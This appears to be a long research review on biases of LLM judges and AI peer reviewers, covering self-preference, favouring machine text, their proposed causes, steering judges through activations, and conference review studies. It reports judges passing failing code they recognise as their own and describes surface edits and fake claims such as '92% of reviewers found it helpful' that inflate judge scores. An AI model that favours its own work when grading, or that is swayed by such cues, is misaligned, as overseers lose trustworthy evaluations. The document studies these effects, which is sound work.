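Human ratings can reveal a preference that all LLM judges share, but subtracting human scores from a judge's scores doesn't isolate that preference, because judges also differ in strictness. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own medical answers 0.75 points lower (out of 5) than the other judges did, but still ranked them above 94% of competing answers.

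Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, deal with this by fitting a regression, a formula that estimates several influences on a score at once:

judge's score = judge's baseline + slope × human score + self-bias + family bias + quality effect + error

The baseline measures how strict the judge is, and the slope measures how closely it follows the human ratings. Self-bias applies only when the judge wrote the answer, and family bias only when a related model did. The quality effect allows for differences between the six qualities the judges scored, such as helpfulness and conciseness. Suppose the slope is 0.8, the self-bias is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. An answer that humans rate at 0.5 then gets 0.40 if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge did.

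The team fitted this to 5,364 answers by nine models, and three trained people rated each answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B was harsher on its own. GPT and Claude judges also favoured related models. The effects were small, but a bias of about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 was as large as the gap between the two leading models.

The regression assumes that the human scores measure quality accurately. If they are noisy, the estimated slope is too flat, and the bias term includes some of the real difference in quality. Noise is a concern here because the raters' agreement averaged only 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but most answers scored near the top, so much of that agreement could occur by chance. Replacing the human scores with scores from unrelated LLM judges gave similar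 results. If the judge has a preference that people don't share, such as for longer answers, and it favours the judge's own answers, the regression counts that as bias too.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues note that the method extends to other biases, so "written by the judge" can become "written by a machine". For example, in the story ratings from Tutone and colleagues, Llama rated the machine stories 0.70 points higher than the human ones on novelty, while readers rated them 0.15 points higher. The machine-text bias is the part of Llama's gap that the readers' ratings don't explain, or 0.70 − slope × 0.15. For any slope between 0 and 1, this is between 0.55 and 0.70 points. The true figure is probably near the top of that range, because Llama's novelty scores for the human stories had no significant correlation with the readers' scores, which suggests a slope near 0.

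### Expert readers and lay readers

Human ratings can separate bias from real differences in quality only if people agree about what is good. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that they don't. The researchers asked 28 writers, nearly all from creative writing master's programmes, to write short excerpts in the style of 50 well-known authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, including 20 sample excerpts from each author. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 of these authors.

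The same 28 writers then compared human and machine excerpts without knowing which was which, and never judged their own work. So did 131 lay readers. Three experts and five lay readers judged each pair, and the majority decided. On writing quality, the machine text won this often:

| Machine text | Pairs | Experts chose machine | Lay readers chose machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | 150 | 17.3% | 56.0% |
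| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | 90 | 62.2% | 68.9% |

Experts preferred the human writing in 82.7% of cases when the models were prompted, but preferred the machine writing after fine-tuning. Lay readers leaned towards the machine text both times, though their 56% is too close to an even split to be convincing with 150 pairs. The much larger group of general readers in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* clearly preferred the machine text.

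Majority voting overstates how much the experts agreed. The eight-to-one result in the larger study is an odds ratio, which corresponds to trained readers choosing the prompted models' excerpt in about 27% of individual judgments. The lay readers agreed with each other only slightly more than chance, so averaging their votes hides very different tastes.

The two groups gave different reasons for their choices. Lay readers praised writing that flowed and was easy to follow, while experts discussed narrative voice, imagery and what a character's actions revealed. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, found a similar divide across five datasets. They modelled the preferences of 101 readers individually, using 17 features of the stories. One group, mainly lay people, gave more weight to readability and rich language, while the other, mainly experts, gave more weight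 to how themes and emotions developed.

The experts seem to have disliked a recognisable machine style, including its clichés, rather than simply preferring human authors. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted models' excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Experts tended to reject the prompted excerpts that the detector scored as most machine-like, and their objection largely went away when the style was absent. General readers were far less sensitive to that style.

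These results mean that one judge can be both biased and unbiased. Imagine a judge that chooses the machine text in 56% of pairs, whichever way the models produced it:

| Machine text | Judge chose machine | Preference measured against experts | Preference measured against lay readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | 56% | +38.7 points | 0 points |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | 56% | −6.2 points | −12.9 points |

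When the machine text comes from prompted models, the judge favours it much more than experts do, but no more than lay readers do. After the models are fine-tuned, the judge favours human text more than either group does, because the readers' choices changed while the judge's stayed the same.

A judge that mostly guesses would also score about 56%, so the score doesn't show that this judge shares the lay readers' taste. LLM judges don't always side with lay readers. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 agreed more with experts than with crowd workers on the coherence, consistency and relevance of summaries, but not on their fluency.

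Which readers to use as the reference depends on what the text is for. Ordinary shoppers are a sensible standard for product descriptions, even if a novelist would dislike the ones they prefer. For a research paper or a literary prize entry, a model judge that agrees perfectly with lay readers could still be badly biased relative to expert readers, whose standard matters more there.

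## Why judges favour machine text

Researchers have proposed four main causes. A judge may recognise its own writing, reward text that it finds easy to predict, share training data with the generator, or respond to surface features such as fluency and formatting. The causes overlap, because a model's habitual phrasing is easy for it to predict, common in text from models that share its training data, and a surface feature. But they should produce different biases. A judge that only recognises its own writing should favour only its own text, while a judge that rewards fluency should favour text from any fluent generator.

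### Self-recognition

In the best-known study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarise news articles. They then showed each model its own summary next to one by a person or another model, and asked either which it preferred or which it had written. The scores below are each model's average confidence in choosing its own summary, so 0.5 means it leaned towards neither summary.

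GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. To test whether recognition drives preference, the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. As a control, they also fine-tuned both models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary. These are GPT-3.5's scores on one of the two news collections:

| What GPT-3.5 learned to pick | Self-recognition | Self-preference |
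|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Its own summary (500 examples) | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| The more readable summary | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| The longer summary | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| The summary with more vowels | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The recognition and preference scores moved together, and the effect carried over to news from the other collection. Panickssery and colleagues took the control results as a sign that fine-tuning had not distorted the link. But those results could have another explanation. The recognition and preference prompts are almost identical, and both ask for the answer "1" or "2", so a model trained to compare lengths may keep doing so in response to either prompt. Its two scores would then match without one causing the other. The team called their evidence initial and suggested paraphrasing a model's text to see whether the preference fades when recognition does.

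Newer models show a similar link on some tasks. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open-weight judges whether each output was their own. On code, the judges passed failing work that they recognised as their own 1.88 times as often as failing work by unrelated models. The ratio was 0.72 for their own failing work that they did not recognise. On a test of following instructions, recognition made little difference (1.16 with recognition, 1.09 without). These are correlations, and whatever makes code look familiar to a model may also make it look correct.

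The main evidence against this account is that models are poor at recognising their own writing. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked models which of ten models had written a text, and their answers were close to chance. When asked whether a text was their own, most rarely said yes, and they scored below the 90% they would have got by always saying no. GPT-4 also rarely said yes in the 2024 experiment when it saw one summary at a time. Comparing two texts side by side is easier, so these results don't rule out that models can recognise their own text in a pair.

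Self-recognition also explains too little of the preference for machine text. In Żatuchin's reanalysis of *AI-AI Bias*, judges shared almost all of this preference and had little extra for their own text. Roytburg and colleagues found that much of self-preference may come from guessing on hard questions. In the 2024 experiment, all three models were best at telling their own summaries from human ones, so what looks like self-recognition may be the ability to tell machine text from human text.

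### Familiarity

A second possible explanation is that judges treat ease of prediction as a sign of quality. A generator mostly picks words to which it assigns a high probability, and other models trained on similar data tend to assign those words a high probability too. A judge that rewards predictable text would therefore favour machine text, whichever model wrote it.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which a person chose between two models' answers. They first confirmed that GPT-4 favoured its own answers. GPT-4 agreed with the human voter 94.5% of the time when the voter preferred GPT-4's answer, but only 42.5% of the time when the voter preferred the other answer.

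To look for the cause, the team calculated each answer's perplexity, a measure of how hard it was for the judge to predict. They grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity and compared the judge's choices with the voters' in each group. Four of the six open models tested at first, and all the Llama models added later, favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For most judges, the pattern was about the same whether or not the pair included the judge's own answer. Since a model's own text is easy for it to predict, self-preference could simply be a preference for low perplexity.

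The experiment could not test the explanation on GPT-4, the most biased judge, because its perplexities were not available. The analysis also didn't control for the answers' length or correctness. Human votes correct for this only in part, since an answer can be hard to predict because it is confused, and a model judge may notice the confusion more reliably than a casual voter.

Familiarity may contribute to judges' biases, but it can't be the whole cause, because later studies found preferences that remain when perplexity is equal. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) gave the judge M-Prometheus-14B pairs of answers in English and Chinese. Differences in perplexity correlated only weakly with its choices, at about −0.3 to −0.4. At the same perplexity difference, the judge was more likely to pick an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when both were in English. Pombal and colleagues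 compared judges' own outputs with others of similarly low perplexity. On code, the judges were still about 1.5 times as likely to pass their own failing work.

Tutone and colleagues provide some support for the familiarity account. In their story experiment, the Llama judge gave lower scores on all 11 qualities as perplexity rose, including novelty and originality, where one might expect less predictable stories to do better. They concluded that the judge favours the style of machine stories over the unpredictability of human ones.

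However, this correlation combines human and machine stories. If the machine stories were easier to predict and Llama scored them higher for some other reason, combining the two groups would produce the same correlation. Among the machine stories alone, the correlation was very weakly positive. Among the human stories it was negative, but readers' scores there also tended to fall as perplexity rose, so lower scores for less predictable stories were not unique to the judge.

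### Following two model families through training

If judges favour text because it is familiar, post-training could make the problem worse. It tends to make a model's writing less varied, and it might also teach the model to favour less varied writing when it acts as a judge. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this with two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training.

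Seven of these copies each wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, which gave 1,389 usable stories. Each story's surprise score is the logarithm of its perplexity under a language model, so a lower score means a more predictable story.

The same copies then acted as judges, each comparing 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Untrained models can't follow instructions reliably, so Nik Khah and Bahreini never asked for a written verdict. They gave the judge an unfinished sentence about which response was better and read off the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token, averaging over both orders. They then fitted this formula:

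probability of choosing story x = a + b × (surprise of x − surprise of y) + c × (difference in log length)

A negative b means that, between stories of equal length, the judge tends to favour the more predictable one. If training made judges favour predictable writing, b would become more negative at each stage.

| Training stage | OLMo-2: change in stories' surprise | OLMo-2 judge: b | Zephyr: change in stories' surprise | Zephyr judge: b |
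|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | – | −0.057 | – | +0.024 |
| After imitating examples | −9.2% | −0.048 | −24.9% | +0.023 |
| After learning from preferences | −7.0% | −0.064 | −24.0% | +0.076 |
| After reinforcement learning | −7.7% | −0.069 | no such stage | – |

The writing clearly became more predictable. For Zephyr, the drop in surprise after the first stage equals a fall in perplexity from about 8 to 5. But the judges hardly changed. OLMo-2's b moved by only 0.012 from the first stage to the last, which adds about half a percentage point to the chance of picking the more predictable story in an average pair, where the two stories differed by 0.40 in surprise. Zephyr's b moved in the opposite direction.

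No trained judge's estimated lean towards predictable stories grew by one point or more. The estimates are imprecise because there were only ten prompts, so Nik Khah and Bahreini also calculated 95% upper bounds on the growth. These were 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most in surprise.

Training did make the judges more likely to pick the longer story when the unfinished sentence asked for the "more creative" one. Both untrained models passed a basic check in which one story was a copy of the other with its words in random order, but the trained judges began to fail it. After its first stage of training, Zephyr chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time. All the judges passed when asked which story was better, so the results for that question are more trustworthy.

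This weakens the idea that post-training creates a preference for predictable text, but it doesn't show that judges have no such preference. Of the seven leans on this question, only OLMo-2's was statistically distinguishable from zero, and it was already there before post-training. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) similarly found self-preference in both untrained and post-trained models. A lean could come from the original training, which consists of predicting text. But OLMo-2's lean was small. With a b of −0.069, the choice would shift by only about 7 points even if one story had 2.7 times the perplexity of the other. In *AI-AI Bias*, the gap between judges and people on GPT-4's product descriptions was 53 points.

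The experiment cannot settle the question. It tested only two families of small judges, and larger ones may behave differently. None of the stories was written by a person, so it didn't test a choice between human and machine text. Each pair also contained stories from different training stages, so a judge that preferred later-stage stories for some other reason would appear to prefer predictable ones. When the researchers adjusted for stage, some of OLMo-2's slopes changed sign, so they did not claim that the judges prefer either predictable or unpredictable stories.

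They tried to fix this by producing both predictable and unpredictable stories with a single model, Zephyr. Asking it for an improbable story didn't make its stories less predictable. Making its word choices more random did, but some of the stories stopped making sense. Choosing the least predictable of its ordinary stories had the same drawback. The two researchers rated eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. A judge with the same preference might be right, and a study that treats a preference for low perplexity as a bias can't rule this out without checking quality separately.

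### Shared training data and lineage

Developers often train a small model on a larger model's answers, then have the larger model grade the small model's answers. The small model may pick up the larger one's phrasing, layout and habits of argument. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that judges favour models trained on data those judges had produced. The judges hadn't written the text they were grading, so authorship alone could not explain the result.

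Judges also favour other models from the same developer. On Pombal and colleagues' coding test, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the checks that its own code had failed. The paper's ratios imply that it also passed about 22% of the checks failed by GPT-oss-120B, OpenAI's open model, but only 2% of those failed by unrelated models. GPT-oss-120B wrongly passed about 30% of the checks GPT-5 had failed but 20% of those it had failed itself, which self-recognition does not easily explain.

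GPT-5 was still about five times as lenient with its own code when Pombal and colleagues used only tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed. They restricted the tests this way because strong models might make subtler mistakes, which any judge would find harder to catch. Judges don't always favour related models, however. On medical answers, the two Llama judges were harsher on each other's work than on that of unrelated models.

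Lineage is a weaker explanation for the general preference, because judges also favour text from generators with no known connection to them. All large models may still be related to some degree, since they learn from much the same web pages and from each other's outputs. Pombal and colleagues found some evidence that judges tend to make the same mistakes. On criteria that every generator had failed, where the only right verdict was "not met", judges from five families agreed with each other more than chance would predict. A common origin could explain this, but separately trained judges might also find the same errors hard to spot.

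### Surface style

Judges may also respond to how a text sounds, regardless of who wrote it. Wataoka and colleagues read cases in which GPT-4 had wrongly favoured its own answer, and found that the two answers often differed in style rather than accuracy. In one case, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 gave the list immediately, while GPT-4 first explained that a language model can't see physical objects. The human voter preferred GPT-3.5's answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own.

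In the story experiment by Tutone and colleagues, readers' ratings of creativity correlated most strongly with novelty, originality, surprise and a few similar qualities. Llama's ratings correlated most strongly with elaboration, meaning detail and development, and did not correlate with surprise. A judge that equates creativity with detail will tend to favour a generator that writes detailed stories. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024) found a similar split using five-sentence stories from people and 60 models. LLM judges and non-experts tended to rate the machine stories as more creative, while experts gave higher ratings to the human stories, which were more novel, surprising and varied but used simpler language.

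These comparisons can't separate style from content, because the texts differ in both. Editing only the style of a text avoids this problem. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) took answers to 4,500 questions and changed their presentation but not their facts or logic. Some edits added linking phrases, scholarly words or plausible citations. Others left the answer alone and attached a note, such as a claim that 92% of reviewers had found it helpful. The edits shifted the scores given by the judges they tested. The size of such style effects varies with the judge.

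The experiment shows that surface cues can change a judge's score. It doesn't measure how much of the preference for machine text these cues explain, because nobody edited human text to sound machine-written or machine text to sound human. Fang and colleagues found that the preference faded as two summaries shared more words, which is consistent with wording playing a role but doesn't isolate its effect.

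### Bias inside the network

Xu, Li and colleagues also looked at what happens inside three open judges of 8 to 14 billion parameters. As a model reads, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. The team looked for a pattern in these numbers that corresponds to bias:

1. They gave the judge an answer with and without a cue, such as the note about reviewers.
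2. They recorded the activations at the last token in both cases.
3. They used the pairs in which the cue had clearly changed the score to estimate a typical shift in the activations, called a direction.
4. They added this direction to the activations while the judge read an answer with no cue, and subtracted it while the judge read an answer with one.

Adding the direction produced biased scores for clean answers, and subtracting it restored the original scores for biased ones. Random changes of the same size had about a tenth of the effect. On three held-out sets of questions, the directions also helped predict when a cue would lower a score.

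*Breaking the Mirror* (2025) applied a similar method to self-preference. It compared a model's activations during biased and unbiased judgments and used the difference to shift a self-preferring judge towards fair verdicts on news summaries.

Both results suggest that a judge's response to a biasing cue is partly separable from its response to content. Neither identifies the cause of the preference for machine text. Xu, Li and colleagues tested seven cues, one of which named GPT-4 or GPT-2 as the author, but none compared human with machine text. They also noted that controlling a score through a direction doesn't prove that the judge normally produces its score that way. The method could still help decide between the possible causes. If the direction for scholarly wording also accounted for a judge's preference for machine text over human text, that would be strong evidence that style is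 the cause.

### Labelled and unlabelled text

The label experiments seem to contradict all of this, because judges often rate a text higher when told that a human wrote it. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, swapping the author labels moved the models' choices by 34 points towards the passage labelled as human.

The effect is smaller and less consistent in recent models that score one text at a time. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) gave three judges four documents that he had written himself, changing only whether the filename named an AI (such as "Document_from_ChatGPT"), a human (such as "Document_from_Sergey") or no one. Each judge scored every version out of 10, 152 times. Compared with a human name or no name, an AI name lowered the average score by 0.09 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.20 for Gemini 4 Argon, but raised it by 0.12 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

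The effect varied between documents, which those averages don't show. Sonnet marked one document down by 0.15 when it had an AI name and marked the other three up by about 0.2. The effect also varied with how the judge received the document. With the filename and text in the prompt, a Claude label raised Sonnet's average for one document from 3.56 to 4.25. When Popov uploaded the document as a file in a different setup, the same label lowered it from 4.77 to 4.49.

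A label can also signal quality. When Panickssery and colleagues correctly labelled the summaries in one news collection, GPT-4's preference for its own was 0.73. When they swapped the labels, it fell to 0.32, so GPT-4 favoured the summaries that carried its name. GPT-4 was the strongest of the three models in 2024, so its name may have influenced the choice more as a sign of quality than as a sign of machine authorship.

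A judge can favour machine text when the texts are unlabelled and human text when they are labelled, because it responds to both style and labels. Suppose readers split evenly between the human and machine texts in a set of pairs. The style of the machine text raises the judge's rate of choosing it by 20 percentage points, and the label "written by AI" lowers that rate by 30. The judge will then choose the machine text 70% of the time without labels and 40% with them. It may have learned its response to the label from people, who often write about AI text as inferior.

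This explanation only works if the judge doesn't fully apply its low opinion of AI writing to unlabelled text, perhaps because it doesn't recognise the author from the prose. The poor results in *Know Thyself?* make that plausible. But Haverals and Martin's models don't show both preferences, since they chose the machine text only 49% of the time without labels.

### Which causes have the best evidence

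As explanations of a general preference for machine text, the four causes rank as follows:

1. **Surface style** has the strongest support. Edits to presentation change scores when the content stays the same, and a shared taste for certain features would explain why unrelated judges favour the same generators. The share of the preference that it explains is still unknown.
2. **Familiarity** has support from several judges and applies to text by any author. But most of the evidence is correlational, preferences remain at equal perplexity, and the lean that Nik Khah and Bahreini measured was small. It may also be partly the same thing as style, because common phrasing is easy to predict.
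3. **Shared training data or lineage** clearly affects how some judges treat related models. It ranks third because judges also favour machine text from models with no known link to them.
4. **Self-recognition** comes last, since models often fail to recognise their own text and recognising it would give them no reason to favour anyone else's.

For a judge's preference for its own developer's models, shared training data or lineage would come first.

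## Language models as reviewers of scientific papers

In peer review, researchers comment on a paper and often score it, and editors or conference chairs use these reviews to decide whether to publish it. Language models now write both papers and reviews. If AI reviewers favour AI-generated text, authors who use a model to write their papers gain an advantage over those who don't.

### How far AI review has gone

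Many reviewers already use language models, with or without permission. At the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, a detector flagged about 21% of the reviews as written entirely by AI and over half as involving some use of AI, according to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026). The rules on AI use vary a lot. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, checked the policies of 63 AI conferences and 48 medical journals. Thirteen of the conferences and 28 of the journals banned reviewers from using AI, while 17 conferences and one journal had no policy. Most of the others allowed it with restrictions. One conference and one journal ran their own AI reviewing.

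The biggest deployment of AI reviewers so far was at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of a large AI society. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers sent for full review received one clearly labelled AI review in addition to at least two human reviews. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations. Generating them all took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

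The system examined each paper in five passes, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check the mathematics and search the web for related work. It then combined its findings into a draft review, checked the draft for unsupported claims and revised it. To test the system, the team planted 783 errors in published papers, one per copy. According to a judge model, the full system caught 64% of them, and a single prompt asking for a review caught 43%.

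The organisers also surveyed authors and committee members, who gave 5,834 responses on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored higher than human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead (0.67 points) for identifying technical errors. AI reviews scored worse on the other three because respondents thought they focused more on minor issues, contained more technical errors and made slightly more unhelpful suggestions. The most common complaint about AI reviews in the written comments was poor judgment of a paper's novelty and importance.

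These ratings have weaknesses. People chose whether to respond, and they knew which reviews were AI-generated. Authors also supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, so the two averages partly reflect different groups of people. Authors may rate human reviews more harshly because human reviewers can get their papers rejected, and the AI reviews' lead was indeed larger among authors than among committee members.

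AAAI-26 shows that AI review is cheap and that many people find it useful. But the AI gave no scores, so the results can't show whether AI reviewers favour machine-written papers.

### Machine-written papers against human ones

*LLM-REVAL* (Li, Gu and colleagues, October 2025) tested this with a simulated conference. A revised version uses three 2026 models, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as reviewers.

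The human papers were 100 ICLR submissions, ten on each of ten topics. ICLR had accepted 41 of them, well above its usual rate, so the sample wasn't weak. For each paper, the team gave the keywords to a research agent built on two DeepSeek models. The agent searched the literature, picked an idea, planned experiments and wrote a paper in the ICLR template.

It predicted the results of the experiments because running them would have cost too much. To stop the machine-written papers from winning on invented numbers, the team capped each predicted improvement at the improvement in the matching human paper.

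A second agent then simulated peer review, with one model playing every role. Three reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 10, the authors replied, the reviewers reconsidered, and an area chair (the person who weighs the reviews) added a rating. A paper counted as accepted if its average score was at least 6. When tested on 100 human papers, half of which ICLR had accepted, this procedure with GPT-5.5 matched the real decision 80% of the time.

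| Reviewer | Average score, human papers | Average score, machine papers | Human paper won | Machine paper won | Human papers accepted | Machine papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 19% | 47% | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 19% | 42% | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 29% | 43% | 47% | 71% |

All three reviewers scored the machine papers higher, and the remaining pairs were ties. The gaps in score are small, at 0.14 to 0.33 points, but the gaps in acceptance look much bigger because so many papers scored close to the threshold. For example, Gemini's average scores differed by only 0.14 points, but its acceptance rates differed by 24 percentage points.

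To test whether the machine papers were simply better, the researchers had people compare them with the human papers. The team used the 15 pairs in which the machine paper outscored the human one by the most, about 0.8 points on average. Thirteen annotators with graduate training in computer science judged the pairs, two to each pair, without knowing who had written the papers. The annotators chose the human paper in 56.7% of judgments and the machine paper in 33.3%, and called the rest ties.

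That is 17 judgments to 10, with three ties. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. The check suggests that people didn't share the AI reviewers' strong preference on these pairs. But the team picked the pairs where the AI reviewers favoured the machine paper most, and any reviewer whose scores contain random error will look wrong on its most extreme cases. The check therefore doesn't measure how large the preference for machine text is across all 100 pairs.

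Part of the gap may also come from the type of research rather than who wrote the paper. The AI reviewers tended to give lower scores to human papers whose main contribution was to expose a failure or risk, such as a bias audit or a study of attacks on models. The team paired these papers with others that proposed a new method and had the same score from real ICLR reviewers. The AI reviewers scored the failure-focused papers 0.31 to 0.48 points lower, a difference at least as large as most of the gaps between machine and human papers. The research agent worked from keywords, so it may have proposed a new method where the human paper reported a problem.

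Rewording a paper can also raise the scores that AI reviewers give it. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) cite this risk in arguing for caution.

### What real conference reviews show

Simulations do not establish whether any of this happens at real conferences. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) studied over 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three large machine-learning conferences, ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text a model had written, and called a text LLM-aided if the share was above 15%. At ICLR 2025, about 3% of papers and 27% of reviews were LLM-aided by this measure.

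For 2026, ICML asked authors and reviewers to declare how freely they use language models, and matched them on that basis. If LLM-aided reviewers favour LLM-aided papers, this policy could make the problem worse.

The raw averages for ICLR 2024 and 2025 do look like favouritism:

| | Human review | LLM-aided review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| LLM-aided paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

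LLM-aided reviews were kinder to everyone, but kinder by an extra 0.38 points to LLM-aided papers. Some research areas might have both more AI use and higher scores, so Sharma and colleagues fitted a regression:

rating = baseline + a × (paper is LLM-aided) + b × (review is LLM-aided) + c × (both are) + effect of research area + error

Here b is the leniency of LLM-aided reviews toward human papers, and c is their additional leniency toward LLM-aided papers. The estimate for c was 0.376 (95% interval 0.221 to 0.532), so controlling for research area changed almost nothing.

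But the regression still compares reviews of different papers, so Sharma and colleagues next compared the two kinds of review within each of 10,945 papers that had at least one of both. The extra kindness fell to 0.096 points, which was no longer clearly different from zero. When they repeated the regression on accepted papers only, c was 0.134 and its interval included zero. NeurIPS and ICML, where most of the available papers were accepted, gave similar null results.

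To find out why, they used one human review of each paper to measure its quality, then compared the remaining reviews. LLM-aided reviews scored the weakest papers about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did, but the difference disappeared for good papers. LLM-aided papers were also much more likely to be weak, with 52% of them in the lowest quality group in the paired data, compared with 27% of human papers.

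These two facts alone can create an apparent preference for machine text even if no reviewer favours it. Suppose LLM-aided reviews add 0.45 points to every paper in the lowest group, LLM-aided or human, and nothing to other papers. The average LLM-aided paper then gains 0.23 points and the average human paper 0.12. The 0.11-point difference is about what the paired comparison found.

So most of the apparent favour disappears after controlling for paper quality, although a small preference remains possible. The regressions still found about 0.5 points of extra leniency towards LLM-aided papers in the middle quality group. The paired comparison found no significant effect there, but it included only 131 LLM-aided papers. A single human review is also a noisy measure of quality, so papers within each group probably still differed in quality.

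### Favour, leniency and a compressed scale

A reviewer aided by an LLM may overrule it or use it only to tidy up the prose. To see what a model does alone, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review papers from the 2025 conferences. They avoided GPT-5 because its training data might have included the real reviews.

GPT-4o gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7, regardless of quality. On the full set of ICLR papers, it scored LLM-aided papers 2.25 points higher than human reviewers did, and human-written papers 1.62 points higher. The 0.63-point difference again looks like a preference for machine text. Among accepted papers at the three conferences, the corresponding differences were all within 0.04 points of zero.

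Scoring papers within a narrow range can be enough to produce the first result. Human reviewers gave LLM-aided papers an average of 4.15 and human papers 5.12. A reviewer that gave every paper 6.5 would therefore exceed the human average by 2.35 points for LLM-aided papers and 1.38 points for human papers. It would appear to favour LLM-aided papers by almost a full point, despite giving every paper the same score. Guessing can similarly distort pairwise tests.

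Three different faults are therefore easy to confuse:

- A lenient reviewer scores all papers too high. Their order stays the same, so a conference could raise its threshold.
- A reviewer with a compressed scale gives good and bad papers similar scores, which loses information about which is which.
- A reviewer with a machine-text preference moves machine-written papers up relative to human ones of the same quality.

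Neither leniency nor compression easily explains the *LLM-REVAL* result. Both can narrow the gap between weaker and stronger papers, but neither can put the weaker group ahead. If the human papers were at least as good as the machine papers, something else must have caused the machine papers' higher average. The evidence that the human papers were at least as good is thin, because it comes from the check on 15 pairs. The two studies also cover different kinds of paper. The agent in *LLM-REVAL* wrote whole papers, while most LLM-aided papers at real conferences are presumably human research with some machine-written text.

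Newer models are not all lenient, but they still use a narrow part of the scale. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, had three models review 300 submissions to ICLR 2026. A third were rejected papers, a third were accepted as posters, and a third were accepted as talks ("orals"), an honour for the top few. The groups covered similar topics. These are the median ratings on a scale from 0 to 10:

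| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none separated orals from posters. Only Gemini was lenient throughout, and it gave 16 of the rejected papers an 8. Claude and GPT-5.4 were about as strict as people on rejected and poster papers, and stricter on orals. No model gave a 0 or a 10, while the human ratings covered the full range.

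The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Each paper's human score is an average of several reviewers' ratings, which allows finer distinctions than a single rating. The human ratings also helped decide which papers became orals, so they were bound to correlate with that outcome. Even so, each model gave posters and orals nearly indistinguishable ratings, which would be of little help to a conference picking its best papers.

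Fichtl and colleagues found more severe versions of both faults when models reviewed 50 other ICLR 2026 papers. Human reviewers gave an average score of 4.3, GPT-5 gave 6.8, and the open models Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL gave 7.9. Human reviewers scored accepted papers 1.53 points higher than rejected ones. The gap was 0.87 for GPT-5, 0.09 for Qwen and zero for Llama. GPT-5 was lenient here, whereas GPT-5.4 was strict in the other experiment. The models, papers and prompts all differed, so it isn't clear which of these mattered.

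A model's leniency can also depend on its role. Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o the human reviews of 230 ICLR papers and asked it to act as area chair. It accepted only 19% of the papers, while the real area chairs had accepted 47%, so the model that was too generous as a reviewer was too harsh when making the final decision. However, real area chairs whose reports showed signs of LLM use accepted slightly more papers than other area chairs did at the same reviewer scores.

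### The case for AI review

Scoring papers well is a different task from writing useful reviews. The strongest evidence in favour of AI reviews comes from *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (2026). King and Worthington deliberately set a high bar by using rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before authors submit them to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality.

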